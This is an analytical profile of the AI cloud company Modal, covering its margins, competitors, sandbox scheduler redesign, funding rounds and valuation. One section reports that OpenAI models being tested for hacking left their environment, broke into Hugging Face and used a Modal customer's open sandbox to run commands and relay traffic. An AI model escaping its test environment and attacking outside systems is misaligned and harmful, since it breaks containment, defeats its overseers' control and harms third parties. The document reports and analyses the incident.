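Modal hasn't published a gross margin, and Sacra's profile of the company doesn't estimate one, but figures for two similar companies give a rough idea. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* puts Fireworks' gross margin at about 50 percent, with a target of 60 percent. Sacra's *Together AI* gives about 45 percent for Together, which rents out GPUs and runs open models for customers. Subscription software companies typically have gross margins above 70 percent.

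If Modal's gross margin were between 45 and 50 percent, its $300 million of annualized revenue would leave $135 million to $150 million a year in gross profit, before salaries and other overheads. The headline valuation would be 31 to 34 times that. A software company with a 70 percent gross margin and the same multiple of revenue would be valued at 22 times gross profit. At a margin of 32 percent, as in the H100 example, Modal would be valued at 48 times gross profit.

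Companies that own their chips report much better margins. Sacra's *Together AI becomes hybrid GPU operator* cites an estimate of about 85 percent for CoreWeave, which buys GPUs and rents them out. The gap is partly accounting, because an owner pays for its chips up front and gross margin may leave out that cost. But owners also avoid paying another company's profit on every hour of computing, which is why Together has been moving into its own data centers.

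According to Renbarger and Weber, rapid growth had quieted most of the investors who worried about resellers' margins by the end of May. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, told them the companies' revenue momentum was "hard to deny". Menlo had just bought Modal shares at the higher price. An unnamed skeptic complained that venture investors were "just doing a revenue multiple" and assuming that margins didn't matter.

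### What the rivals sell

Modal grew fast, but so did Fireworks and Baseten. Renbarger and Weber report that Fireworks' annualized revenue rose from $250 million in late October to more than $800 million in late May. Sacra's *Baseten* estimates that Baseten's rose from $200 million in December to $600 million in March. Modal's fivefold rise is therefore good evidence of general demand for inference and sandboxes, but weaker evidence that customers preferred Modal.

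The companies charge in different ways. Fireworks and Together bill much of their inference by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of a word. BTW Media's *Together AI and the margin test inside the GPU hour* explains that Together also rents dedicated GPUs by the minute and whole clusters either reserved or on demand.

| Company | Main offer | How it charges |
|---|---|---|
| Baseten | running customers' own models, or open ones | GPU time or use of a model |
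| Fireworks | running and adapting open models | tokens or GPU time |
| Together | open models and GPU clusters | tokens or GPU time |
| Modal | running any program a customer writes | seconds of computing |

The unit of billing determines who gains when software improves. If a million tokens can be produced in half the GPU time, a company that charges by the token collects the same revenue and pays half as much for GPUs, until competitors force its price down. Modal charges for GPU time, so its customer's bill falls by half immediately. Modal employs engineers who make the free inference engines faster, so some of its work lowers what customers pay for each answer. It gains only if customers respond to lower bills by running more or moving work from elsewhere.

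Baseten is probably the closest of the three to Modal, because it also specializes in customers' own models. Sacra notes that Baseten can run inside a customer's own cloud account, which suits companies that aren't allowed to send data elsewhere. Bubna told Latent Space that Modal's specialty is adding and removing GPUs automatically, which some competitors can't do. A customer with models in several regions needs this in each region separately, because demand peaks at different hours.

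E2B and Daytona compete with Modal for sandboxes. Modal supports GPUs better than E2B does, and a customer can run its model and its sandboxes on the same platform. Wu praises Modal for this, since Cognition uses it for both inference and millions of sandboxes. A company that only wants somewhere to run code has less reason to prefer Modal, especially since speed differences shrank on real work in the test by Daytona's employees.

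The large clouds could be the most dangerous competitors. Sacra's *Modal's Serverless GPU Advantage Eroded* describes how they copied the main attraction of serverless GPUs, which is that customers pay nothing when they have no traffic. AWS added this to SageMaker, its service for running AI models, in November 2024, and cut SageMaker's GPU prices by up to 45 percent in June 2025. Google's Cloud Run also shuts down idle GPUs and bills by the second. Many businesses have already committed to spending a certain amount with AWS or Google, so they can try these services without a new supplier or a new budget.

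Modal has partly offset this advantage by selling through the clouds' own marketplaces, where customers can pay for it out of the same commitments. The 2026 shortage also made cheap GPUs at AWS less of a threat. SemiAnalysis reported that by March, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s there. But Modal rents machines from both AWS and Google, which can serve their own customers first in a shortage.

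### The commodity argument

The Information reported that, less than a year before inference companies boomed, its journalists kept hearing the worry that inference would become a commodity, because the large clouds could build the same product themselves. Buyers of a commodity see no difference between suppliers except price, so competition pushes the price down toward cost and the supplier with the lowest costs wins.

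Critics can point out that all these companies can run the same open models. Maheshwari considers the free engines so good that almost nobody can make money by selling one. Customers can also switch suppliers easily. Activant Capital explains that Together and Fireworks use OpenAI's request format, so a customer can leave OpenAI for either of them by changing one address in its program. Moving between the two should be about as simple. Maheshwari counts Modal among the independent inference companies, which he expects to consolidate within 18 months, with two or three of the largest surviving at scale.

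This argument is stronger against companies that sell tokens than against Modal. Modal's customers run their own programs on its platform, with instructions for hardware and scaling, so leaving takes more work than changing the address they send requests to, but less than a complete rewrite. When the Latent Space hosts raised concerns about lock-in, Bubna replied that customers still own their code, which should reassure them but also means they can leave.

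Bernhardsson thinks GPUs are the part of the business that will become a commodity. In the General Catalyst interview, he argues that companies that own chips aren't very different in the long run, and that profits will go to the software layer above the chips. He therefore describes himself as "not a GPU hoarder", though he doesn't rule out buying some. He also thinks a startup should choose a problem that takes one or two years to solve, because anyone can copy a product that takes two months to build.

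In the spring of 2026, GPUs were scarce, and their owners could raise prices and choose their customers. His argument depends on supply catching up, after which Modal could rent GPUs more cheaply and choose among competing suppliers. But a glut would also make Modal's service less valuable, because a large part of what it charges for is avoiding the waste of idle GPUs. If GPUs rented for $1 an hour, a customer could leave half of them idle and hardly notice the cost.

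## Summer 2026: a million sandboxes and an intrusion at a customer

When Modal closed its Series C, one AI lab already wanted to run 1 million sandboxes at once on Modal's platform. Modal's scheduler, the software that picks a machine for each new sandbox, could handle only 50,000 per customer, according to Weld and Adams's *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*. Amplify had reported twice that number for the lab, so either the lab had a special arrangement or Amplify's figure was too high.

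### Why the old scheduler slowed down

Kubernetes has the same problem in a simpler form. By default it places containers one at a time, and in the worst case it compares each one with every machine. Placing a million containers on 20,000 machines would then require 20 billion comparisons, which would take more than half an hour even at a ten-millionth of a second each.

Kubernetes also keeps one central record of what is running where, and each container adds several entries to it over its lifetime. Every machine writes to this record at regular intervals to confirm that it is still working. If 20,000 machines each do this every ten seconds, the record has to handle 2,000 writes a second in addition to the entries for containers.

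Modal had written its own scheduler, which could place many sandboxes in parallel but still depended on a central database. Each request joined a queue, and Modal wrote it to the database. After the scheduler picked a machine, a central check confirmed that the same space hadn't gone to another sandbox, and Modal wrote to the database again. At two writes per sandbox, creating a million in one minute would require about 33,000 writes a second to a single database that Modal couldn't easily split.

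Finished sandboxes caused trouble too. Modal ran a separate follow-up process for each one, so when many closed together, the work piled up.

Modal's engineers decided to start again. Four of them built a prototype in eight days in a rented house in Miami Beach, but the whole project took months, partly because they had to rebuild every existing sandbox feature on the new system.

### Machines that accept or refuse

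The new system has no central record that must be up to date before a sandbox can start. It works as follows:

1. Each machine keeps track of its own free space and regularly posts an update to a shared feed.
2. Many scheduling servers read the feed, and each keeps its own copy of the fleet's state in memory.
3. A customer's request goes to one of these servers, which picks a machine from its copy and contacts that machine directly.
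4. The machine starts the sandbox if it still has room and refuses if it doesn't.
5. Modal writes most of the permanent records afterwards.

A request now needs only two trips across the network and one short calculation. If demand doubles, Modal can add scheduling servers without making the existing ones slower. The feed is still shared, but Weld and Adams expect it to work for well over 100,000 machines. After that, they could split it into several feeds.

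The scheduling servers' copies are always slightly out of date. Suppose machine 7 has room for one more sandbox, and two servers receive requests at the same moment. Both copies show the free space. The old system's central check would have decided which request got the space. Now both servers contact machine 7, which accepts the first request and refuses the second, so it never takes on more than it can hold. The second server then has to try another machine, and its customer waits a little longer.

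The opposite error can also happen. A machine that has just emptied still looks full until its next update arrives, so it may sit idle briefly while requests go elsewhere.

Refusals cost little if they are rare. If every attempt has the same chance of a refusal, then:

average attempts per sandbox = 1 ÷ (1 − share of attempts refused)

A sandbox needs an average of 1.1 attempts at a refusal rate of 10 percent, two at 50 percent and ten at 90 percent. The system is therefore fastest when the fleet has plenty of spare capacity, which Modal has to pay for.

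Writing records late is also risky. If a machine fails just after starting a sandbox, the sandbox may disappear before Modal has a permanent record of it. An AI lab has good reason to accept this risk in exchange for speed because it can repeat a lost training attempt, but a bank wouldn't want to process payments this way.

### A million in under a minute

Weld and Adams tested the new system by creating 1 million sandboxes as fast as they could. It took less than a minute, a rate of at least 16,700 sandboxes a second. The main limit on speed was the software that sent the requests.

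A sandbox counted as created once it had a machine and had begun to start, even if it wasn't yet ready for use. In a random sample of 10,000 sandboxes, the median time from the customer's request until the sandbox could run code was under half a second. Choosing a machine took only tens of milliseconds of that.

The slowest starts took longer than Weld and Adams wanted, though they don't say how long. They blame much of the delay on sandboxes that start together on the same machine and compete for its network and kernel. In Linux, for example, only one program at a time can change certain network settings. During development, the new scheduler sent sandboxes to machines so quickly that some waited tens of seconds for their turn, and Modal had to change how it connects sandboxes to the network.

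Slow starts matter more at this scale. If one sandbox in a thousand is badly delayed, a lab that starts a million has 1,000 late attempts, and its training system may have to wait for them before it can compare results.

At the scale of the test, a lab that ran a million of the smallest sandboxes for 100 hours a month would pay roughly $25 million a year at list price. That is 8 percent of Modal's annualized revenue in May.

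Modal's profit would depend on how many sandboxes it could fit on each machine. According to Weld and Adams, a million sandboxes require tens of thousands of machines. That is plausible if the machines are small, since a four-core machine is full once 32 sandboxes have each reserved an eighth of a core. DeepSeek fits about 2,400 on each of its machines. Most sandboxes use only a small part of what they reserve, so Modal could earn more by packing them more tightly. They would then slow down if too many became busy at once.

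Customers could switch to the new system from 12 August, according to Modal's *Python SDK Release Notes* (2026), and Modal planned to make it the default in version 1.6.0 of its software. Releasebot's *Modal Release Notes* (2026) dates that version to 28 September.

### An outside test with 100,000

ComputeSDK, which publishes daily speed tests of sandbox providers, organized a larger test for June. ComputeSDK's *Scale Invitational 2026* lists six participants, including Modal and E2B, and a goal of running 100,000 sandboxes at once on each.

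The test was harder to design than ComputeSDK expected. Its founder, Snelling, writes in *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far* that the first version sent up to 10,000 requests from a single machine and mostly measured that machine's limits. It also closed each sandbox soon after creating it, so a provider that created and deleted sandboxes quickly could pass without room for 100,000 at once.

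In the final version, 1,000 machines sent the requests, and each handled up to 140 sandboxes. ComputeSDK ran a short command in every sandbox to check that it worked, kept them all open until the total reached its peak, and then ran the command again.

The table gives average waits for three of the providers, taken from ComputeSDK's *Sandbox milestones* and the matching results for E2B and Isorun. Isorun's creation time combines the averages ComputeSDK reported for three parts of the run.

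| Provider | Sandboxes that worked | Creating the sandbox | Running the first command | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | 106,540 | 0.34 s | 1.38 s | 1.72 s |
| E2B | 109,813 | 0.74 s | 0.38 s | 1.12 s |
| Isorun | 114,980 | 0.10 s | 0.03 s | 0.13 s |

Modal created sandboxes faster than E2B but took longer to run the first command, perhaps only because the two companies report a sandbox as created at different stages of its startup. Total time is therefore the fairer comparison, and Modal's was the longest of the three.

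ComputeSDK warns that its test isolated only whether each provider could keep 100,000 sandboxes running, and all of them did, so the results don't prove that Modal had the slowest product. ComputeSDK doesn't specify which of Modal's two systems it tested, but the June figures may well describe the old one, because customers couldn't switch to the new one until August. If so, the old system could run at least twice the usual limit of 50,000 sandboxes for a single customer, which makes Amplify's figure for the lab more believable.

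The result matters more for Modal's position among its rivals than for its speed. Running 100,000 sandboxes at once was impressive when Amplify cited it, but by June several smaller companies could do the same. Modal's test was ten times larger. If outsiders could reproduce it, Modal would have an advantage with the biggest AI labs, though few other customers need a million sandboxes.

### An OpenAI agent in a customer's sandbox

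On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later, Reuters' *OpenAI rogue agent compromised customer at second tech firm* (2026) reported that the intruder had also compromised one of Modal's customers. It cited Modal chief technology officer Bubna and two other people familiar with the matter.

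The intrusion took place in early July. The agent attacked Hugging Face from the customer's sandbox, running commands there and sending traffic out through it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report.

Bubna said that the customer had published an "unauthenticated endpoint", an internet address that accepts requests without checking who sent them. This one let anyone run code in the customer's sandboxes. He said the agent had not compromised Modal's platform or its isolation in any way.

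Early coverage was less clear on this point. Fortune (2026) wrote that the agent had accessed Modal's systems, but reported that Hugging Face had amended its account to clarify that the agent had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI named Modal and agreed that Modal's platform was intact. The three accounts aren't fully independent, since OpenAI quotes Modal's assurance, but Hugging Face was the main victim and had no obvious reason to protect Modal.

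The difference matters to Modal's business because customers pay Modal to keep their sandboxes isolated from one another. If the agent had broken through that isolation, it might have reached other customers' sandboxes.

A source told Axios that the sandbox was connected to CyberGym, a test of AI models' hacking skills. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that the same project produced ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agent was supposed to be taking. Jingxuan He, a University of California, Berkeley researcher who worked on CyberGym, told Bloomberg that several versions existed and that he didn't know who had set up the one on Modal. He said whoever set it up had failed to secure it.

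OpenAI declined to comment on the Modal customer and referred Reuters to a public update. OpenAI (2026) said its models had entered four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face intrusion. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the other two. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that the intrusion had spread to other accounts on those services.

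By then OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased research model involved and restricted access to it. It had also tightened the controls on its research systems, which slowed its research somewhat. The security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check OpenAI's account, and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing how the models had behaved.

### Who may use a sandbox

Modal's gVisor layer provides isolation, which limits what a program can do to the machine it runs on and to the other programs there. gVisor treats a stranger's program exactly like the customer's, so limiting who can run a program requires access control.

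Suppose a university puts a page online where job applicants can submit a program to run in a Modal sandbox, but forgets to require a login. A stranger could then submit his own program. Modal's isolation would still keep it from reading other customers' files, but the program could read any files and passwords the university put in the sandbox, use computing time the university pays for, and attack other companies over the internet. The attack would appear to come from the university's sandbox.

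A login would keep the stranger out. The university could also give Modal a list of domains the sandbox may contact. Modal then blocks requests to any others and records them in the customer's logs, according to Modal's *Product updates*. The list wouldn't stop a stranger from running code, but it would make the sandbox much less useful for attacking others.

Modal publishes a table that divides security duties between itself and its customers. The main entries are:

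| Area | Modal's duty | Customer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted code | Provide isolated sandboxes | Run such code only in them, with limits on time, resources and outgoing traffic |
| Internet addresses | Encrypt the traffic | Decide which addresses to make public and how to check who is using them |
| Passwords | Provide secure storage | Keep them out of sandboxes that run untrusted code, and replace them regularly |
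| Software flaws | Fix the platform, within 24 hours of a critical fix becoming available | Fix its own programs and the libraries they use |
| Monitoring | Watch the platform | Watch its own applications |

By this division, the open address was the customer's mistake. But Modal's security page was less explicit in June 2026, when its list of customer duties mostly covered backups, data recovery and outages. It told customers to use access controls, but only to protect their data during backup and recovery, and it gave no guidance on public addresses or untrusted code. The incident may have prompted Modal to expand the list.

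A provider also influences security through its default settings, because many customers never change them. Modal's *Proxy Tokens* lists several ways to put a program online, and most of them require a secret token from anyone who sends a request. The exception is Web Functions, which give a customer's function a web address that is public unless the customer chooses to require a token. An earlier version of the guide, Modal's *Proxy Auth Tokens*, shows that these addresses were already public by default in June. None of the published accounts identifies the feature that the affected customer used, so it is unclear whether this default played any part.

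A public default suits a company website or a form that anyone may fill in, but it is dangerous for a function that passes incoming code to a sandbox. A developer in a hurry may not notice the difference.

Managers can now block public addresses across a whole Modal account, so attempts to create one fail. But a manager has to know about the setting and turn it on. If Modal required a token by default for Web Functions too, a customer who forgot to restrict access would get an error message instead of an open sandbox. Customers who want a public page would have to change one setting.

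## September to December 2026: the $15.75 billion round and the fall in AI shares

Modal doesn't seem to have lost much business because of the July intrusion. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue rose from $545 million that month to $825 million in September. On 14 October, Bernhardsson (2026) announced in *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* that annualized revenue had passed $1 billion and that Modal had raised another $750 million.

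The new round valued Modal at $15.75 billion. *Ex-Spotify-svensken* (Colliander, 2026) describes that figure as post-money, which means investors valued the company at $15 billion before their investment. They received 4.8 percent of Modal for $750 million, whereas in the spring the company had given up about 10.6 percent for $355 million.

Accel, which had first bought Modal shares in May, led the round. Stanciuc reported that all the existing investors took part and that Kleiner Perkins joined them. A high price raised the reported value of the shares Accel already held, but Accel also had to pay that price for its new ones. Kleiner Perkins had no earlier shares that could rise in value.

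Modal plans to spend part of the money on services for reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, according to *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). By October it was renting from more than 20 clouds, up from 13 in May. It also had Endpoints, a service that offers a library of open models to customers that don't want to build their own. That puts Modal in more direct competition with Fireworks and Together.

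### Growth or a higher multiple

A startup's valuation can rise because its revenue has grown or because investors pay more for each dollar of revenue. The table shows each of Modal's recent valuations as a multiple of its annualized revenue.

| Price | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series B, September 2025 | $1.1 billion | $60 million (Modal) | 18 |
| First tranche, using the figure from Temkin's sources | $2.5 billion | $50 million | 50 |
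| First tranche, using Sacra's estimate for the end of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $160 million | 16 |
| Second tranche, May 2026 | $4.65 billion | $300 million (Modal) | 15.5 |
| Series D, October 2026 | $15.75 billion | just over $1 billion (Modal) | just under 16 |

The multiple of 50 was calculated from a revenue figure that was probably months old. The other multiples are all between 15 and 19.

The multiples also depend on the date of the revenue figure. General Catalyst's price was under discussion in February, but the first tranche closed in April. If revenue grew steadily between Sacra's estimates for December and May, it was about $275 million at the closing, and the first investors paid only 9 or 10 times that. The Series B multiple also fell as revenue grew. When The Information reported the talks, the proposed $1 billion valuation was 25 times the latest revenue figure it had, which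 was nearly $40 million a year for March 2025. By the time Modal announced the round, the multiple was down to 18.

Revenue growth explains nearly all of the rise in Modal's valuation since May. At an unchanged multiple of 15.5, revenue of $1 billion would have taken the valuation from $4.65 billion to $15.5 billion, so a higher multiple accounts for only $250 million. If May's revenue was $330 million, as Sacra estimates, growth alone would have taken the valuation to $14.1 billion and a higher multiple would have added the other $1.7 billion. The multiple was still lower than at the Series B, when it was 18. At that multiple, Modal would have been worth about $18 billion in October.

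Still, paying the same multiple for a larger company is a bigger bet. The investors in May paid 15.5 times revenue, but revenue had more than tripled by October, so the price they had paid was less than five times October's revenue. For October's investors to do as well by the middle of March 2027, Modal would need annualized revenue of about $3.4 billion. It would have to add $2.4 billion in five months, after adding about $700 million in the previous five.

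Investors usually pay less for listed companies. Colliander quotes the venture investor Pär-Jörgen Pärson, who says comparable listed companies are valued at five to eight times revenue and has warned of a sharp correction in Swedish AI valuations. At those multiples, Modal's $1 billion of annualized revenue would value it at $5 billion to $8 billion. That is more than May's price but at most about half of October's.

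The comparison is rough, partly because listed companies mostly grow more slowly and investors often value them on a full year's actual revenue. If Modal grew steadily between the figures it has disclosed, its revenue in the twelve months before the Series D was roughly $325 million. The October valuation was about 48 times that revenue, whereas a multiple of eight would have valued Modal at only $2.6 billion.

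### Checking the $1 billion

Modal didn't explain how it calculated its run rate, as EconoTimes' *NYSE Names Modal CEO for Live Discussion After $750 Million Round* (2026) points out. The figure could come from one month, one week or even one busy day.

Bernhardsson wrote in his announcement that Modal had grown more than fifteenfold in a year. If he meant revenue, Modal's revenue was about $67 million or less in October 2025. That is consistent with the $60 million that Modal gave for September 2025, which steady growth would have raised to about $66 million by October. These figures make Sacra's estimate of $90 million for June 2025 even less plausible.

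Bernhardsson also wrote that usage had tripled since May. Revenue had grown about 3.3-fold, so most of the increase must have come from customers using more computing rather than from higher prices. That matters because GPU rents had climbed steeply over the winter, and a reseller that only passed on its suppliers' price increases would also report higher revenue. But he didn't define usage, and both numbers are rounded.

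One large customer could distort a run rate taken from a short period. Bernhardsson's example of fast growth is Jev, a product from TypeSafe AI, for which Modal processed a trillion tokens in its first three days. Even if TypeSafe paid Modal a dollar per million tokens, the bill would be $1 million, or a little over 1 percent of a month's revenue at the new rate. A full month at that pace would bring in $10 million, about 12 percent, so a monthly figure of $83 million can't have come mostly from Jev. The distortion would be larger if Modal had annualized the launch days alone.

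Sacra's estimates suggest growth was slowing in percentage terms. Revenue rose by about 29 percent a month between May and July, 23 percent a month between July and September, and 21 percent in the following month. The amount added each month still increased, from about $110 million to $175 million. The slowdown is uncertain because these are estimates for whole months and Sacra's earlier ones were sometimes hard to believe. A slowdown would be unsurprising, since even 21 percent a month would multiply revenue almost tenfold in a year.

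### Sandboxes fell behind the rest

In May, Sandboxes brought in more than a third of Modal's revenue. By October, revenue from Sandboxes had reached $300 million a year, according to Stanciuc, but the rest of the business had grown faster.

| | May 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | more than $100 million | $300 million | less than 3 times |
| Everything else | less than about $200 million | about $700 million | at least 3.5 times |
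| Total | about $300 million | just over $1 billion | 3.3 times |

Sandboxes therefore supplied less than 30 percent of the revenue Modal added between May and October. This weakens Bernhardsson's claim that AI coding was "driving everything", at least for the months after he made it. In his October announcement, he credited a wider range of uses, including the background agents of Cognition, Ramp and Linear, video generation at Runway, robot training at Physical Intelligence and drug discovery at Chai Discovery.

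The claim could still be partly right, because Modal counts inference for coding products, such as Cognition's, outside Sandboxes. The split is also less certain than the table suggests. EconoTimes notes that Modal didn't say whether it calculated the Sandboxes figure in the same way as the total. If the $300 million was a month old and Sandboxes revenue was growing by 20 percent a month, it would have reached $360 million, or 36 percent of revenue, and kept pace with the rest of the company.

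Modal has started close to 3 billion sandboxes since 2023, up from just over 1 billion in May, so customers launched almost 2 billion in five months, or about 13 million a day. If annual sandbox revenue grew steadily from a little over $100 million to $300 million, Modal took in about $75 million from sandboxes in those five months. That is around 4 cents per sandbox, enough to buy two hours of the smallest size at the December list price. DeepSeek's median container sandbox lasted 17 minutes, so Modal's customers probably either keep some sandboxes open much longer or choose larger ones.

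The change in the mix makes Modal somewhat more exposed to GPU rents, because sandboxes use few GPUs. Modal is still investing in sandboxes and plans to run them on Nvidia's Vera processor after testing how much work the chip can handle. It also offers Secret Injection, which lets an agent log in to another company's software without seeing the password. Deutscher explains that this protects passwords from misbehaving agents as well as from attackers.

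### What May's investors gained

By October, the investors in May's second tranche had roughly tripled their money on paper, and those in April's first tranche had made about five times theirs. The exact figures depend on the method of calculation.

| Method | Second tranche | First tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the announced valuations | 3.4 times | 6.3 times |
| Leaving out new cash | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
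| Comparing share prices | 3.1 times | 5.1 times |

The first method is the simplest, but it counts the $750 million that new money added in October as a gain for earlier investors. The second divides the pre-money valuation of $15 billion by $4.65 billion, which gives 3.2. For the first tranche, it assumes a post-money valuation of $2.5 billion in April, a second tranche of $150 million and no other new shares. The first investors' shares would then have gained 80 percent by May, when the pre-money valuation was $4.5 billion, and risen to 3.2 times their May value by October.

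But the $2.5 billion was most likely pre-money, so 5.8 is too high. Modal also created other shares over the summer and probably set most of them aside for employees. At October's price of $106.14, a $15 billion pre-money valuation corresponds to 141.3 million shares, 6.5 million more than after the May round. Share prices already reflect both factors, so the last row is the best estimate.

The $205 million invested in the first tranche was now worth about $1.05 billion, and the $150 million invested in the second was worth about $460 million. General Catalyst and Redpoint did best on the shares they bought in April, but the difference between the two prices mattered much less than the decision to invest at all. Nobody had received any cash from these gains.

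### Rivals' valuations

Investors bid up Modal's competitors too. The next table covers the two rivals that were valued higher than Modal early in the year and adds fal, which runs image, video and audio models for developers. Where a company sold shares at two prices in one round, the table uses the higher price.

| Company | Late 2025 | First half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
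| Baseten | $2.15 billion (September) | $5 billion (January), $13 billion (June) | $30 billion (December) |
| Fireworks | $4 billion (October) | no round | $17.5 billion (July) |
| fal | $4.5 billion (December) | $8 billion (April) | $16 billion (November) |
| Modal | $1.1 billion (September) | $4.65 billion (May) | $15.75 billion (October) |

The figures for fal come from *Fal raises $1.3 billion as AI inference startup doubles valuation to $16B* (Rojas, 2026). *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026) gives Fireworks' July valuation. *Baseten Nears $1.5 Billion Funding Round as Inference Demand Surges* (PYMNTS) gives Baseten's earlier valuations.

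Modal's and Baseten's valuations both rose about fourteenfold from September 2025, while Fireworks' and fal's roughly quadrupled from later and higher starting points. Modal had the lowest valuation of the four at the start of the period and remained slightly below the others at the end.

Modal's price was also unexceptional relative to its revenue. A source told Bloomberg that fal had reached $800 million of annualized revenue earlier in the year, so its $16 billion valuation was about 20 times that. Fireworks' revenue had already passed $800 million in May, so its July valuation was at most 22 times revenue. Baseten said in December that its recurring revenue had tripled since its June round. If that revenue was at least $600 million in June, the level reported for the end of March, it had reached at least $1.8 billion, and the $30 billion valuation was at most 17 times that. Investors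 were paying similar multiples for all four companies, so Accel is less likely to have overpaid for Modal in particular, though investors may have been overpaying for the whole group.

Shortages affected these companies differently. Burkay Gur, fal's chief executive, said the company couldn't serve all its customers in the summer and had to limit their requests. Rojas reports that fal will use its new money mainly to buy more computing power and hire staff. Modal had dealt with the shortage by adding suppliers.

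Baseten also sold shares at two prices in each of two rounds. In June some investors bought in at a valuation of $11 billion and others at $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Baseten is raising $1.5bn at up to $13bn*. In December the valuations were $26 billion and $30 billion, according to Webrazzi's *Baseten, 30 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 3 milyar dolar yatırım aldı* (2026). The higher valuation was 15 to 18 percent above the lower one each time, compared with 86 percent in Modal's spring round. Because Baseten's two December valuations were so close, the average can't have been far below the $30 billion headline figure.

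Baseten was also expanding into Modal's market. *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Baseten had bought Blaxel, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, and Parsed, which helps with reinforcement learning. Its chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, said it also planned to buy its own data center capacity, which Modal has so far avoided.

### The November sell-off

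AI shares fell sharply three weeks after Modal's round. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, lost 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. They also feared that the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data center construction.

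Chip companies fared worse. The PHLX index of their shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) put the Nasdaq at 24,187 after another drop on 4 December, slightly below its close on 5 November.

Many of Modal's customers are startups that pay for computing with investors' money, so a lasting shortage of funding would reduce its revenue. Slower construction of data centers would keep GPUs scarce and rents high. That would raise Modal's costs, because it rents its GPUs, but it would also make customers more eager to avoid paying for idle ones.

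Investors were still funding AI companies in early December. Baseten's December round is the most useful evidence, because Bloomberg had reported its two prices on 30 October, before the worst of the fall. Baseten then closed the deal at the same prices and raised $3 billion instead of the expected $2 billion or so. The investors may have felt bound by terms they had already discussed, but nothing obliged them to put in more money. On the same day, Modal's customer Cognition raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion, which it could spend on Modal's platform or on its own machines.

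Modal itself had only minor news. On 27 October the New York Stock Exchange named Bernhardsson as a guest on its program NYSE Live, but neither the exchange nor Modal announced a listing.

### Why Modal's valuation didn't move

Modal's valuation remained at $15.75 billion throughout the sell-off. A listed company's market value falls whenever its share price does, even if only a small fraction of its shares change hands. Modal is private, so its valuation stays at the last price until it sells more shares, goes public or finds a buyer.

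Some private shares trade between rounds on marketplaces such as Forge and Nasdaq Private Market, but such trades are few, and companies can usually restrict them. Venture funds also regularly estimate the value of their holdings, typically starting from the price set in the latest round, but they rarely publish estimates for individual companies.

A company can also wait for a better price. Modal had just raised $750 million, so it didn't need to sell shares in November. If the market recovers before its next round, the fall won't appear in any announced valuation. Companies that can choose when to raise money tend to do so when prices are high, which makes private valuations look steadier than they would if the shares traded every day.

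If Modal's shares had fallen by 12 percent, as the Nasdaq did from its record, the company would have been worth about $13.9 billion. If they had fallen by a quarter, as the chip index did, it would have been worth $11.8 billion. But Modal may also have grown since the round. If its revenue kept growing by 20 percent a month, it was about 36 percent higher by 4 December. At a revenue multiple a quarter lower, the company would then still have been worth about $16 billion.

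The share price would have to fall 67 percent from October's $106.14 before May's second-tranche investors had a paper loss, and 80 percent before the first-tranche investors did.
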